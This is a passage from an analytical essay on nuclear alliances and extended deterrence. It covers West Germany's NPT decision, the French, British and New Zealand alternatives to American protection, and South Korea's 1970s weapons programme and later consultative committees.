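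Adenauer meanwhile began to look for an alternative. In October 1956 he made his minister for atomic affairs, Franz Josef Strauss, minister of defence. By December 1957 West Germany was secretly working with France and Italy on a joint nuclear weapons project. Building the weapons on French territory would have complied with the letter of the 1954 pledge. American officials knew that the three governments were collaborating, but not how far the work involved nuclear weapons. De Gaulle cancelled the project after about six months, when he returned to power in June 1958, and West Germany never tried again.

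France therefore ended the only West German attempt to obtain a bomb. Washington might not have stopped it. Eisenhower, unlike Kennedy after him, had no objection to a German bomb, on the principle of "one main enemy at a time", according to the National Security Archive's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question Part 1*, an introduction to a set of declassified American documents.

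In March 1958 the West German parliament, the Bundestag, agreed to equip the army with missiles that could carry American nuclear warheads, which would stay in American custody. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was content with this "so long as the key of the cupboard is in American hands". Thousands of West Germans protested. Helmut Schmidt, then an opposition deputy, compared the decision to the 1933 law that gave Hitler dictatorial powers. Schrafstetter notes that most voters nevertheless felt safer with Adenauer and NATO, and the protest movement had lost most of its strength by 1960.

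### The Multilateral Force

The Multilateral Force would have given West Germany a share in nuclear weapons without control of any, since the United States would have kept a veto over firing them. The participating allies would have jointly owned and paid for a fleet of surface ships carrying nuclear missiles, with sailors of several nations on each ship. The idea began under the Eisenhower administration, and Kennedy revived it. He suspected that the Germans might lose interest once they saw "how little they were getting for their money".

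American officials hoped that the fleet would stop the Germans from wanting more. They also meant it to keep the Germans from making a nuclear deal with France, with which they signed a friendship treaty in 1963, and eventually to bring the British and French forces under NATO. A State Department memorandum titled "Dangers from a Psychotic Germany" warned that a Germany shut out of the nuclear club might seek its own arrangement with the Soviet Union. President Johnson told the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that some 17-year-old in Germany would be a "little Hitler" in three years unless they solved the problem.

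West German politicians encouraged these fears. Strauss argued that discrimination against Germany could produce "a new kind of Führer" who would promise the country nuclear weapons and get them. They also supported the fleet because it would tie American nuclear weapons more closely to Europe's defence. In the end, only West Germany firmly backed it.

Britain wanted to keep its own deterrent independent and disliked giving Germans access to nuclear weapons. De Gaulle at first thought the fleet might be useful for keeping the Germans from building their own bomb, but he later campaigned against it because it would have bound West Germany to Washington instead of Paris. Smaller allies doubted it was worth the money. The Soviet Union refused to sign any treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while the plan was under consideration, and one of its diplomats said the fleet would expose West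 Germany to "the nuclear disease".

After China tested its first bomb in October 1964, a nonproliferation treaty became more urgent for Washington, and that December the Johnson administration agreed to let the plan for a NATO nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force, lapse quietly. Lanoszka calls its replacement, the purely consultative Nuclear Planning Group, a defeat for Bonn.

### Troops and dollars

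The six American divisions in West Germany put American gold reserves at risk, because the soldiers changed dollars into marks to spend locally and foreign governments could exchange dollars for American gold at a fixed price. The foreign-exchange cost of the troops rose from $345 million in 1956 to $749 million in 1962, while West Germany's gold reserves more than doubled. American negotiators therefore asked Bonn for "offsets", meaning that it would buy a dollar's worth of American weapons for every dollar the United States spent on defending Europe from German soil.

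American officials linked keeping the troops in West Germany to these payments, usually in private. In October 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk promised publicly that the six divisions would stay as long as they were needed. The day before, he had told the West German defence minister that this depended on the payments. McNamara later told a West German minister that he "was making no threats", but that the United States could not possibly accept the loss of gold if Germany stopped paying.

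Adenauer's successor, Ludwig Erhard, wanted closer relations with Washington and promised to make the offset payments in full, but getting him to do so was harder. His cabinet froze defence spending, and in 1965 and 1966 it cut taxes and expanded welfare while the economy slowed. In the first year of the 1964 offset agreement, West Germany paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion total.

In September 1966 Erhard went to Washington to ask for more time to make the offset payments, and Johnson refused. A month later the Free Democrats, the junior party in his coalition, left the government in a dispute over raising taxes to close the budget deficit. The offset payments had made the deficit worse, and the failed visit discredited a chancellor who had staked his reputation on American friendship. But Erhard was already unpopular, and his own tax cuts had contributed to the deficit. Schrafstetter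 also attributes his fall to the Multilateral Force, which he had backed with his prestige before the Americans traded it for a treaty with Moscow. The offset dispute probably hastened his fall but is unlikely to have caused it alone.

Threatening to remove the troops had thus helped bring down the chancellor most willing to cooperate and produced little money. A 1967 settlement let the United States withdraw 35,000 military personnel and gave Bonn more freedom to pay by buying American government bonds.

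The offset dispute was about money, and the American threats to withdraw troops worked against keeping West Germany non-nuclear, because Adenauer had turned to France and Italy when he thought the troops were leaving. Kennedy did once link the troops directly to nuclear weapons, telling Britain's defence minister in September 1962 that if Germany started a weapons programme, the United States "might even have to 'haul out'" of Europe. But the British record of this remark is not evidence that anyone in Bonn heard it.

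### The treaty debate in Bonn

In the autumn of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators made a breakthrough on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few weeks later, a grand coalition of the two largest political groups, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, took office in Bonn under Kurt Georg Kiesinger. The treaty would close both gaps in the 1954 pledge, and West Germany would owe the new promise to the Soviet Union as well.

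Conservatives called the Non-Proliferation Treaty "a Versailles of cosmic dimension", after the treaty that had punished Germany in 1919. Strauss, now finance minister, feared that it would leave Germany "boxed in" (Payne, 2026, *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*), and told Kiesinger in February 1967 that he would fight it. An American paper from that April, *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (National Security Archive, 1967), traced all the German objections to Bonn's unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons forever without some progress towards reuniting the country.

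Some objections were technical, and other non-nuclear states shared them. Opponents feared that international inspectors might steal industrial secrets from what was becoming one of the world's most advanced civilian nuclear industries. They also feared that the treaty might outlast NATO, leaving Germany with neither a bomb nor a protector, and that Moscow would use the vague wording on "indirect" control to attack nuclear sharing. Bonn's disarmament commissioner, Swidbert Schnippenkötter, explained that the wording was deliberately vague because the two superpowers disagreed.

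The foreign minister, Willy Brandt, wanted better relations with Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, a policy known as Ostpolitik. In July 1968 he wrote to Kiesinger that the policy's credibility depended on signing the treaty. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia the following month strengthened the treaty's opponents, and Kiesinger asked the Foreign Office what would happen if Germany refused to sign.

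The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, an introduction to documents from German archives, describes sharp disagreement among the diplomats. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, thought the alliance would benefit if the treaty failed and could survive even if Germany caused the failure. Schnippenkötter expected the American reaction to be no more than "a certain annoyance" among Democrats.

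Their colleague Otto Hauber was much less relaxed. In a secret memorandum, *Note requested by the Federal Chancellor* (Hauber, 1968), he warned that refusing to sign the treaty would severely strain relations with the United States, "on whose protection we are relying", and isolate Germany within NATO. The Soviet Union would increase its pressure and Ostpolitik would stall. German reactors might have trouble getting imported fuel. In return, Germany would keep a theoretical right to share nuclear weapons with countries outside the treaty, although its allies would watch it more closely than before. Hauber thought the pressure to sign would last for years and that Germany probably could not withstand it without unacceptable consequences.

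Kiesinger put off deciding whether to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because Strauss was threatening to break up the government over it. The election of 28 September 1969 ended the deadlock by letting Brandt form a coalition with the Free Democrats. His government signed the treaty on 28 November. The Bundestag voted on ratification in February 1974, and the government completed the process on 2 May 1975, according to *Bonn und die Bombe* (Kuentzel, 2014).

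### Did the United States force the decision?

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that American protection was not enough to make West Germany give up the nuclear option, and that the United States also had to threaten to abandon it. Many scholars have instead assumed that an alliance prevents proliferation by making the weaker ally feel safe. In *Article Review 50* (Miller, 2016), a favourable assessment, the political scientist Nicholas Miller explains that in Gerzhoy's theory the protector must both threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if it does not. This works better the more the ally depends on the protector's forces. Gerzhoy counts 12 of 27 states under American protection that explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, which Miller sees as support for the premise that protection alone is not enough.

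Lanoszka doubts that such threats can work, because threatening to abandon an ally that wants a bomb for fear of abandonment seems unlikely to make it stop. In Gerzhoy's theory, the threat can work if it depends on whether the ally builds the bomb. If, to use invented numbers, Bonn puts the chance of American help in a war at 80 per cent with or without a bomb, a troop cut that lowers the chance to 50 per cent in both cases makes a bomb more attractive. A threat to leave only if Bonn builds a bomb might lower the chance to 10 per cent with a bomb and leave it at 80 per cent without one, which makes a bomb less attractive. The threat backfires if Bonn concludes that the Americans would like an excuse to leave, as it might easily have done when American officials were also threatening to remove troops over unpaid bills.

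Archival evidence is needed to establish whether the threat worked. Gerzhoy draws on published histories of Adenauer's period and original documents, but Lanoszka says Gerzhoy's argument about the treaty depends on the record of a single meeting. In February 1968, Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, received Rainer Barzel, a leading Christian Democrat whom Kiesinger had sent to Washington. According to the American transcript, Rostow told him that if Germany refused to sign and armed itself with nuclear weapons, it would "tear apart the Alliance" and might well be destroyed. The transcript is good evidence that a senior American official delivered the warning, but an American record cannot establish what effect it had in Bonn.

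The German evidence suggests that the warning had little effect. Lanoszka points out that Barzel left it out of his written summary for Kiesinger, though he could have passed it on in person. Seven months later, Hauber's list of the harms of refusing the treaty did not include the departure of American troops, which would be a strange omission if the government was acting under that threat. Rostow had also warned against refusing the treaty and building a bomb, and Bonn had already decided not to build one. Lanoszka cites work by Jonas Schneider and Makreeta Lahti, who found that the Johnson administration had chosen "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion". Schneider put his objections directly to Gerzhoy in *Correspondence* (Schneider and Gerzhoy, 2016).

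The timing also makes it hard to credit Rostow's warning. Kiesinger had conceded in 1966 that Germany could not reject a non-proliferation treaty, and he softened his public criticism during 1967. Gerzhoy attributes the softer tone to heavy American pressure, while Lanoszka suggests the earlier hostility had been a bargaining tactic. When Germany finally signed, the Nixon administration was mostly standing aside, and one American document credited the "absence of pressure" with reducing emotional resistance.

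Lanoszka allows that dependence may have mattered. He quotes Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr, who wrote in 1968 that Germany could not risk acting alone against its allies and that straining relations with its protector was especially serious. Kiesinger said the following year that "there is of course nothing you can do against a superpower". Lanoszka describes this pressure as diffuse and "more psychic than actual".

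That description agrees with much of Gerzhoy's argument. A government that knows how much it depends on its protector can work out the likely consequences of defiance for itself, so the protector may never need to make a threat that historians could find. Hauber appears to have done this in his memorandum. But he also worried about Moscow, the smaller allies and Germany's reputation, so Washington was not the only source of pressure. Brandt also wanted to sign for the sake of Ostpolitik.

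The evidence best supports the view that West Germany's dependence on the United States made a permanent refusal of the treaty unlikely under any government. The 1969 election explains why West Germany signed when it did, since Kiesinger's government had the same American protection and did not sign. No specific American threat is needed to explain why West Germany signed or when. Such a threat might have mattered more if West Germany had been building a bomb, but an American intelligence estimate of June 1963 found no sign of plans for an independent weapon. Miller suggests that the United States had no credible reputation for punishing allies over nuclear programmes until the 1970s, when it put much heavier pressure on South Korea.

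### What Bonn gained

West Germany used the long delay to bargain. The treaty's drafters limited it to an initial 25 years, which gave Bonn some protection against being bound forever, although the members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy agency, would carry out the international controls, which eased the fear of industrial espionage. The United States also declared that a future federal European state could have nuclear weapons if Britain or France was part of it. Henke finds that three West German governments used their ability to build a bomb as a bargaining tool, which won them a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group and changes to the treaty's details but not its core.

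Signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty brought more visible gains for Ostpolitik, helping open the way to a treaty with Moscow in 1970 and to United Nations membership in 1973. American troops and nuclear weapons stayed in West Germany, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not oblige the United States to keep them there.

West Germany also kept most of its nuclear industry, including the ability to enrich uranium and extract plutonium from used fuel, so it could still have built a bomb fairly quickly. By 1976 it had seven power reactors running and twelve under construction, and it was selling sensitive nuclear technology to Brazil over American objections.

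## France, Britain and New Zealand: alternatives to full dependence

West Germany kept the ability to build a bomb but accepted American protection instead of building one. Three other allies each turned down part of that bargain. France built its own nuclear force and took its troops out of NATO's command. Britain also built a force, but bought the missiles from the United States. New Zealand lost its American guarantee because it would not admit ships that might be carrying nuclear weapons to its ports.

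### Suez and the French bomb

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, whose owners were mostly British and French. That autumn Britain and France, in secret agreement with Israel, attacked Egypt to take the canal back. They had not told President Eisenhower, who demanded a ceasefire and refused to support the falling pound until he got one. The Soviet premier hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France. Britain agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, and France could not carry on alone.

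After the Suez crisis, British leaders concluded that they must never again be so far out of step with Washington, while French leaders concluded that they could not entrust France's security to an ally that might side against it. French scientists had been doing secret weapons research since 1954, and the government sped it up within weeks of the crisis. In April 1958 a later government ordered a first test for early 1960. De Gaulle inherited the bomb project when he returned to power in June 1958, and the test took place in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960.

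In September 1958 de Gaulle proposed to Eisenhower and Macmillan that the United States, Britain and France jointly decide Western strategy worldwide, including any use of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower would not give France a veto. De Gaulle then withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO command and refused to host American nuclear weapons that France did not control. The United States moved its nuclear-capable aircraft from France to Britain and West Germany.

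De Gaulle believed that any state, not just the United States, would risk destruction only for its own survival. He therefore argued for a national force, so that the decision to use nuclear weapons would belong to the country under attack. At a press conference in January 1963 he said that nobody, even in America, could tell whether, where, when or how American nuclear weapons would defend Europe. He added that those weapons were still the essential guarantee of world peace, so he was not proposing to do without them.

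France could never match the Soviet arsenal, but French strategists thought it needed only a force that could destroy more than France was worth to an invader. They called this the deterrence of the strong by the weak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the attacker values France at 10 and a small French force could inflict a loss of 100. The attack stops being worthwhile once the attacker puts the chance of French retaliation above 10 per cent. With an American arsenal that could inflict a loss of 1,000, a chance above 1 per cent would be enough. The threat to use the smaller force therefore has to be more believable, and de Gaulle claimed it would be, because France would be fighting for its own existence.

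France would not survive the exchange either, which weakens this argument. If a French president fired at Moscow to stop an invasion, France would be destroyed instead of occupied. McNamara also objected to small national forces, calling them "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent" in a June 1962 speech. He wanted one centre of control for all Western nuclear weapons, so that a limited war would have some chance of staying limited.

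American policy towards the French nuclear force was inconsistent. In 1964 the Johnson administration ordered officials not to help France develop strategic nuclear weapons or the means to deliver them, and it later held up the sale of powerful computers to the French weapons laboratory. But the United States also sold France twelve tanker aircraft, which the French bombers needed to reach targets deep in the Soviet Union. From the early 1970s the Nixon administration secretly advised French missile and warhead designers. American hostility slowed the programme and made it more expensive but did not stop it. The bombers went on alert in 1964, and the first missile submarine followed in 1972.

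### The withdrawal of 1966

On 7 March 1966 de Gaulle wrote to President Johnson that France would leave NATO's integrated military command and wanted all foreign forces not under French authority off its soil. The forces had until April 1967 to leave, which meant moving tens of thousands of American service personnel and their dependants. NATO moved its military headquarters from the outskirts of Paris to Mons in Belgium, and its political headquarters to Brussels.

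Secretary of State Rusk asked de Gaulle whether his order to withdraw included the American soldiers buried in French cemeteries. But President Johnson told his officials not to quarrel with de Gaulle and had the troops leave on time. Johnson had few good ways to punish France. A Soviet army would have had to cross West Germany to reach France, and the American divisions there stood in its path, so the United States could not stop protecting France without also ceasing to protect West Germany.

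De Gaulle understood this and withdrew France only from NATO's military command. France remained a party to the North Atlantic Treaty, kept its seat on NATO's council and kept troops in West Germany. In 1967 its chief of staff agreed with NATO's supreme commander on how those troops might fight alongside NATO forces in a war. France could wait until a war began to decide whether to join it, which protected it from entrapment, while American forces further east still protected it from invasion. France returned to the military command in 2009 but has stayed out of nuclear planning.

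By 1974, NATO had come to recognise in its Ottawa declaration that the French and British forces had a deterrent role of their own (quoted in *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a June 2026 brochure from the French Ministry for the Armed Forces). Hoell (2026), in *Second Centers of Nuclear Decisionmaking*, explains that these forces deter because an enemy who expects the United States to hesitate must still worry about Paris and London, and an enemy who destroys one ally's weapons may still face another's.

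France therefore gained the final decision over its own weapons and lost little protection. The main cost was financial. At the peak of the effort in the 1960s, the nuclear force took around half of the military equipment budget, leaving less for the conventional army. France also carried out 17 nuclear tests in Algeria and 193 in Polynesia to develop the force, exposing local people to fallout although they had no part in planning it.

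### Britain: from Skybolt to Trident

Britain tested its first bomb in 1952 and had a force of long-range bombers by the end of the decade. Soviet air defences were improving, so the bombers would soon need a missile they could launch from a distance. In March 1960 Eisenhower agreed to sell Britain one called Skybolt, which the Americans were developing for their own bombers. Macmillan in turn offered a Scottish base for American submarines, although the two governments kept the deals formally separate. Britain then cancelled Blue Streak, its own ballistic missile.

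In late 1962 McNamara cancelled Skybolt. It was expensive, its first five test flights had failed, and the United States had better missiles on land and at sea. Washington saw this mainly as a procurement decision, but it meant that Britain's bombers would soon be useless and that nothing was in development to replace them. Some American officials welcomed the result because they wanted Britain to give up its nuclear weapons, and many British politicians suspected that this had been the purpose of the cancellation.

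Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau in the Bahamas that December and warned him that the British government might fall and a more anti-American one might follow. Kennedy agreed to sell him Polaris, the missile American submarines carried. Britain would build the submarines and warheads and assign the force to NATO, except when its government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. That exception left the final decision to Britain. Macmillan got a better weapon than the one he had lost, because Kennedy did not want to humiliate his closest ally.

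Kennedy offered Polaris to France as well. De Gaulle turned it down in January 1963, partly because France did not yet have submarines or warheads for it. At the same press conference he vetoed Britain's application to join the European Economic Community. He had several reasons, including what he saw as Britain's dependence on the United States, of which the Nassau agreement was a recent example.

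The successor to Polaris, Trident, has been in British service since 1994 on similar terms.

| Part of the system | Who controls or supplies it |
|---|---|
| Order to fire | The British prime minister, with no American code or consent |
| Submarines | British yards, with some American equipment |
| Warheads | British laboratories, using a design close to an American one and some American parts |
| Missiles | The United States, from a pool that the two navies share |
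| Missile maintenance | A US Navy base at Kings Bay, Georgia |

The force is operationally independent. A British submarine at sea carries its missiles and warheads, and its crew can fire them on the prime minister's order even if the American president objects. British weapons have no equivalent of the electronic locks that would stop a Belgian or German pilot from using an American bomb without American permission.

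Over a longer period Britain depends heavily on the United States, because it cannot make or overhaul the missiles itself. In 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, judged that if all American cooperation stopped, the force would probably last "months rather than years". The government might keep a few missiles going for longer by taking risks with their reliability. The United States cannot stop Britain from firing in a crisis, but it could make Britain a non-nuclear state, or nearly one, within a few years.

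It is hard to tell how much influence this gives Washington. Harold Wilson refused to send British troops to Vietnam in the 1960s, while Britain was still waiting for its Polaris missiles. Johnson resented the refusal but delivered the missiles. This is good evidence that the United States did not simply trade missiles for obedience, but British governments may still avoid serious quarrels because they know what they could lose. An official can work out such consequences without any American threat, as Hauber did in his memorandum in Bonn.

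Britain saved money by buying American missiles because it paid only a small part of their development cost, but its nuclear force is still expensive. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK-France deepen nuclear defence ties in first joint exercise* (2026) puts planned spending at £63 billion over four years, or nearly £16 billion a year. That figure includes new missile submarines and a new warhead, but also a new class of attack submarine that will carry no nuclear weapons.

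### New Zealand's nuclear-free policy

New Zealand had no interest in a bomb of its own. French tests in the Pacific had helped create a strong anti-nuclear movement there, and in 1973 the government sent frigates to the test site in protest. In July 1984 the Labour Party won an election after promising to keep nuclear weapons out of the country's ports. The new prime minister, David Lange, wanted to remain in ANZUS, the 1951 security treaty with Australia and the United States. Polls suggested that most voters wanted both the treaty and the ban.

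The ban conflicted with the US Navy's policy of neither confirming nor denying that a particular ship was carrying nuclear weapons, which was meant to keep that information from enemies. In early 1985 the Americans asked to send the USS *Buchanan*, an old, conventionally powered destroyer that could carry nuclear depth charges. Lange's government could not establish whether it had any on board, so it refused the visit. A 1987 law made the ban permanent. It allows the prime minister to admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that the ship carries no nuclear weapons, and it bans nuclear-powered ships.

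Within days of the refusal, the United States pulled out of joint exercises and cut the flow of military intelligence. In August 1986 it formally suspended its security obligation to New Zealand under the treaty. American officials were less worried about losing New Zealand's ports than about other allies, including Australia and Japan, following its example, so they wanted the policy to have visible consequences.

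The price was real but modest:

- **Intelligence.** New Zealand lost most of the military intelligence that it had received directly from the United States. It stayed in the signals intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries and continued to work closely with Australia.
- **Exercises.** Its navy missed RIMPAC, the large American-led exercise in the Pacific, from 1984 until 2012. When its ships came back, the Americans made them dock at a civilian port instead of Pearl Harbor.
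- **Trade.** The Reagan administration imposed no sanctions. Australia obtained a free-trade agreement with the United States in 2004 and New Zealand did not, but New Zealand had also stayed out of the invasion of Iraq, and American dairy farmers did not want its competition.

The clearest economic pressure on New Zealand in those years came from France. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. The ship was about to protest against French nuclear tests. New Zealand jailed two of the agents, and France obstructed New Zealand's exports to get them back. Under a 1986 settlement by the UN secretary-general, France apologised, paid compensation and stopped opposing New Zealand's butter sales to Europe, and New Zealand handed the two agents over to French custody. The United States, New Zealand's formal protector, had no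 help to offer in the dispute, and its guarantee lapsed a month after the settlement.

New Zealand's defence spending fell from roughly 2 per cent of national income in the mid-1980s to about 1 per cent in the 2000s, even though the country had lost its protector. Narang treats low spending as a sign that an ally trusts its protector, but in this case it was a sign that New Zealand saw few threats.

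This was largely due to geography. The nearest large country is Australia, which is friendly and more than 2,000 kilometres away. The Soviet Union had no reason to invade New Zealand and no practical way to do it. Australia also kept its own alliance with the United States, so two stronger navies still wanted to keep hostile fleets out of the surrounding waters. Like France, New Zealand continued to benefit from American power that was there for other reasons. Poland or South Korea would not have these advantages, so New Zealand's experience shows only that a country nobody threatens loses little by leaving.

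Relations slowly recovered. President George H. W. Bush took nuclear weapons off American surface ships in 1991, which resolved most of the original dispute. New Zealand troops fought beside Americans in Afghanistan after 2001, and in November 2016 an American destroyer visited New Zealand for the first time in more than thirty years. New Zealand had kept its antinuclear law, and the American guarantee remained suspended.

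### What Britain and France now offer

Doubts about Washington have led other Europeans to look to the British and French nuclear forces, and have brought those forces closer together. On 10 July 2025, Britain and France announced in the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025) that their forces were independent "but can be coordinated". They also agreed that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response from both, though they did not specify a nuclear one. The IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025), an analysis from a London research institute, notes that Britain had never publicly considered such coordination with anyone except the United States, and France had never done so with anyone.

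British ministers told Parliament in a written statement that an enemy could face the combined nuclear forces of Britain and France, and that the two countries would strengthen their "ability to make joint decisions if needed". Officials from the prime minister's and president's offices now run a joint steering group, which first met in Paris on 10 December 2025, according to the UK government's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration*. That winter, British representatives watched the French air force rehearse a nuclear strike. On 20 and 21 October 2026, British Typhoon fighters escorted French Rafales on a simulated strike over the Mediterranean, with no nuclear weapons on board. The UK Ministry of Defence stressed that each country still makes its own nuclear decisions.

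France has made a wider offer. On 2 March 2026, at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany, President Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence" (Macron 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). Partners may join French nuclear exercises and support French nuclear missions with conventional forces. France may also send parts of its strategic air force to partners' territory in some circumstances. Macron named Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark as partners, and Norway has since shown interest. He also ordered an increase in the number of French warheads, which had been below 300 since 2008, and said France would no longer publish the figure.

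Macron said France will not share the decision to use nuclear weapons, or the planning and execution of a strike. France alone will define the vital interests for which it would use them. He also ruled out a guarantee "in the strict sense of the term", arguing that a rigid one would lower the threshold for nuclear war and make French behaviour easier to predict. He added that other nuclear alliances offer no such guarantee either, which is true of the American treaties.

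France's partners would in some ways have less influence than members have through NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. France excludes partners from planning and reserves the right to fire a single nuclear warning shot at its sole discretion. Partners' aircraft would not carry French nuclear weapons, so partners could not withhold pilots from a strike. *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), from the Polish state research centre OSW, adds that France does not plan to station nuclear weapons abroad. The French institute Ifri interprets the speech as allowing aircraft to deploy only temporarily, during a crisis.

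Germany has obtained the most from France. The *Joint declaration of President Macron and Chancellor Merz* (2026) set up a steering group to discuss doctrine and the right mix of conventional forces, missile defence and French nuclear weapons. The first joint exercise, in July, involved only two French fighters, two German fighters and a tanker (OSW, 2026). Merz then announced that German conventional forces would join a full French nuclear exercise before the end of the year (*German Military to Join French Nuclear Exercise for First Time*, Arms Control Today, 2026). Sweden held its first nuclear-deterrence exercise with France in November, again without nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*, 2026).

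The French government says openly that it expects to benefit. Spreading its aircraft across Europe would make them harder to destroy on the ground. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, the minister, Catherine Vautrin, lists greater strategic depth for France as the first objective and showing commitment to European security as the second. Ford cites the analyst Frank Kuhn, who argues that the aircraft's survival is probably the real purpose of the dispersal. Macron has also asked partners to help build early-warning systems, air defences and long-range conventional missiles, and said that France would clearly gain from sharing this work. A protector with its own reasons for being on an ally's territory may be more reliable than one that is there as a favour, although French aircraft that disperse to Poland to avoid attack could also leave for the same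 reason.

### A new protector or an additional one

De Gaulle's argument against relying on the United States also applies to relying on France. Macron answers that a threat to the survival of France's closest neighbours would also endanger France. Geography partly supports him. Van Hooft observes that the United States, an ocean away from both its allies and its enemies, is well placed to detach itself from a European war. France borders Germany, so it would find this harder. But Macron's argument is much stronger for Germany and Belgium than for Estonia, which is much further from France and is not on his list.

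Being on the list does not guarantee a country French protection. The French Ministry for the Armed Forces says that France's vital interests in Europe are not defined by which countries take part, and that only the president can judge how far those interests extend. They may also cover a country outside the scheme. Macron announced the policy in a speech, and his successor, who will take office after the spring 2027 election, could drop it just as easily.

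Relying only on France would therefore mean depending on a different foreign president, one who has fewer weapons and offers less consultation. Nobody is proposing this, and the French government insists that its forces add to American extended deterrence and cannot replace it. *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans* (Höller, 2026) reported that the Trump administration seemed to approve. The practical question is what an ally gains from a second protector.

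A French nuclear force may add a good deal to deterrence. In the invented example from the first section, an attacker who stood to gain 10 and lose 1,000 was deterred if the chance of retaliation was above 1 per cent. Suppose the attacker puts the chance of an American response at 0.6 per cent and of a French one at 0.5 per cent, and would lose 1,000 from either. Neither chance alone is enough to deter it. If the two decisions are independent, the chance of at least one response is 1 − (0.994 × 0.995), or about 1.1 per cent, which is just enough. The gain is smaller if France would act only when the United States did, or if a French strike would do much less damage.

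The ally would be hardly more reassured, because the chance that neither protector acts is still almost 99 per cent. It would gain more in its everyday dealings with Washington. A threat to withdraw protection is less frightening to a country with another protector, even a weaker one, so the country can refuse more of what the first protector asks. Britain adds less to this than the size of its arsenal would imply, because it relies on the United States to service its missiles. If the United States broke with Europe so completely that it stopped doing so, the British force would start to decay just when Europeans needed it most, leaving France as the only lasting alternative.

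Macron said that Europeans had become used to depending on security rules that others had made, sometimes without their knowledge. Under his offer, the partners would know more about the rules but still would not make the final decision. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) lists preventing proliferation among the policy's aims. France now hopes its neighbours will accept relying on a foreign president for their survival, although it built its own bomb to avoid doing so.

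## South Korea: repeated attempts to gain a say

In the 1970s South Korea began pursuing its own nuclear bomb, as France had, but the United States stopped it. De Gaulle could ignore American displeasure because American divisions in West Germany stood between France and the Soviet army. South Korea had no such buffer against North Korea, whose army was less than 60 kilometres from Seoul, and it relied on American troops, loans and reactor technology. Since then South Korean governments have mostly sought a say over American nuclear weapons instead.

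### Park Chung-hee's weapons programme

Park Chung-hee, a general who had ruled since a coup in 1961, believed he had earned American protection by sending soldiers to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam, about 50,000 of them at the peak. But in 1969 President Nixon said that Asian allies should supply most of the soldiers for their own defence, and the next year the United States told Park that it would withdraw one of its two divisions from South Korea. Park protested, but about 20,000 American soldiers left in 1971.

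Park then set up a secret weapons committee, which recommended building nuclear weapons. They would use plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel and must be chemically separated from the spent fuel. His officials negotiated to buy a separation plant from France and a research reactor from Canada. The reactor was the same type as the one that had produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in May 1974. That test made American officials look harder at such purchases, and by early 1975 they had concluded that South Korea was in the first stages of a weapons programme. They thought it might have a limited capability within ten years.

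Washington first pressed the suppliers, France and Canada, to hold back. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, partly to keep its Canadian reactor deals alive. A week later Saigon fell to North Vietnam, and in June Park told an American columnist that his country would have to build its own weapons if the United States removed its umbrella. James Schlesinger, the American defence secretary, went to Seoul in August to promise that American forces would stay. He also warned Park that a nuclear weapons programme would put the alliance at risk.

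In December the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, warned South Korea that buying the French plant would put at risk both the wider security partnership and the American technology and credit it needed for the large nuclear power industry it was planning. Washington was holding up a loan for the country's second power reactor. If South Korea gave up the plant, it could expect more help with civilian nuclear energy. It cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

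These threats fit Gerzhoy's theory of alliance coercion much better than anything American officials said to West Germany. South Korea had a real programme to stop, the penalty depended on whether the programme went ahead, and the cancellation came within weeks of the warning. But the episode also supports Lanoszka's objection that talk of leaving makes allies want a bomb, because Park had started the programme while American troops were withdrawing.

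The same thing happened again on a smaller scale. In 1977 President Carter announced that he would withdraw all American ground combat troops, and Park's scientists continued some of the relevant research under a civilian label. Carter suspended the withdrawal in July 1979, after Congress had objected and American intelligence had sharply raised its estimate of North Korea's army. That October the head of Park's intelligence service shot and killed Park. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power afterwards, wanted American recognition and closed what was left of the programme. In 1981 he was one of the first foreign leaders President Reagan received at the White House.

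### From weapons to committees

President George H. W. Bush withdrew the last American nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991 as part of a worldwide cut. He mainly wanted to persuade Moscow to secure or destroy its battlefield weapons as the Soviet Union fell apart. Around the end of that year, the two Koreas signed a declaration renouncing nuclear weapons and plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. North Korea broke it and tested a bomb in 2006. South Korea still has no such plants, so despite its large reactor industry, it has less nuclear latency than Japan.

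The South therefore faced a nuclear-armed enemy with no American bombs on its soil and no forum like NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. In October 2010 the American and South Korean defence ministers agreed to create an Extended Deterrence Policy Committee. *Extended Deterrence Policy Committee* (Lewis, 2010) welcomed the idea, but Lewis wondered what the members would talk about. NATO's members could discuss real operations because some of them would deliver the bombs. South Korean forces had no part in using American nuclear weapons, so the new committee might turn into "yet another seminar on nuclear deterrence". Lewis suggested that it plan for missile defence and conventional operations, to which South Korea could contribute.

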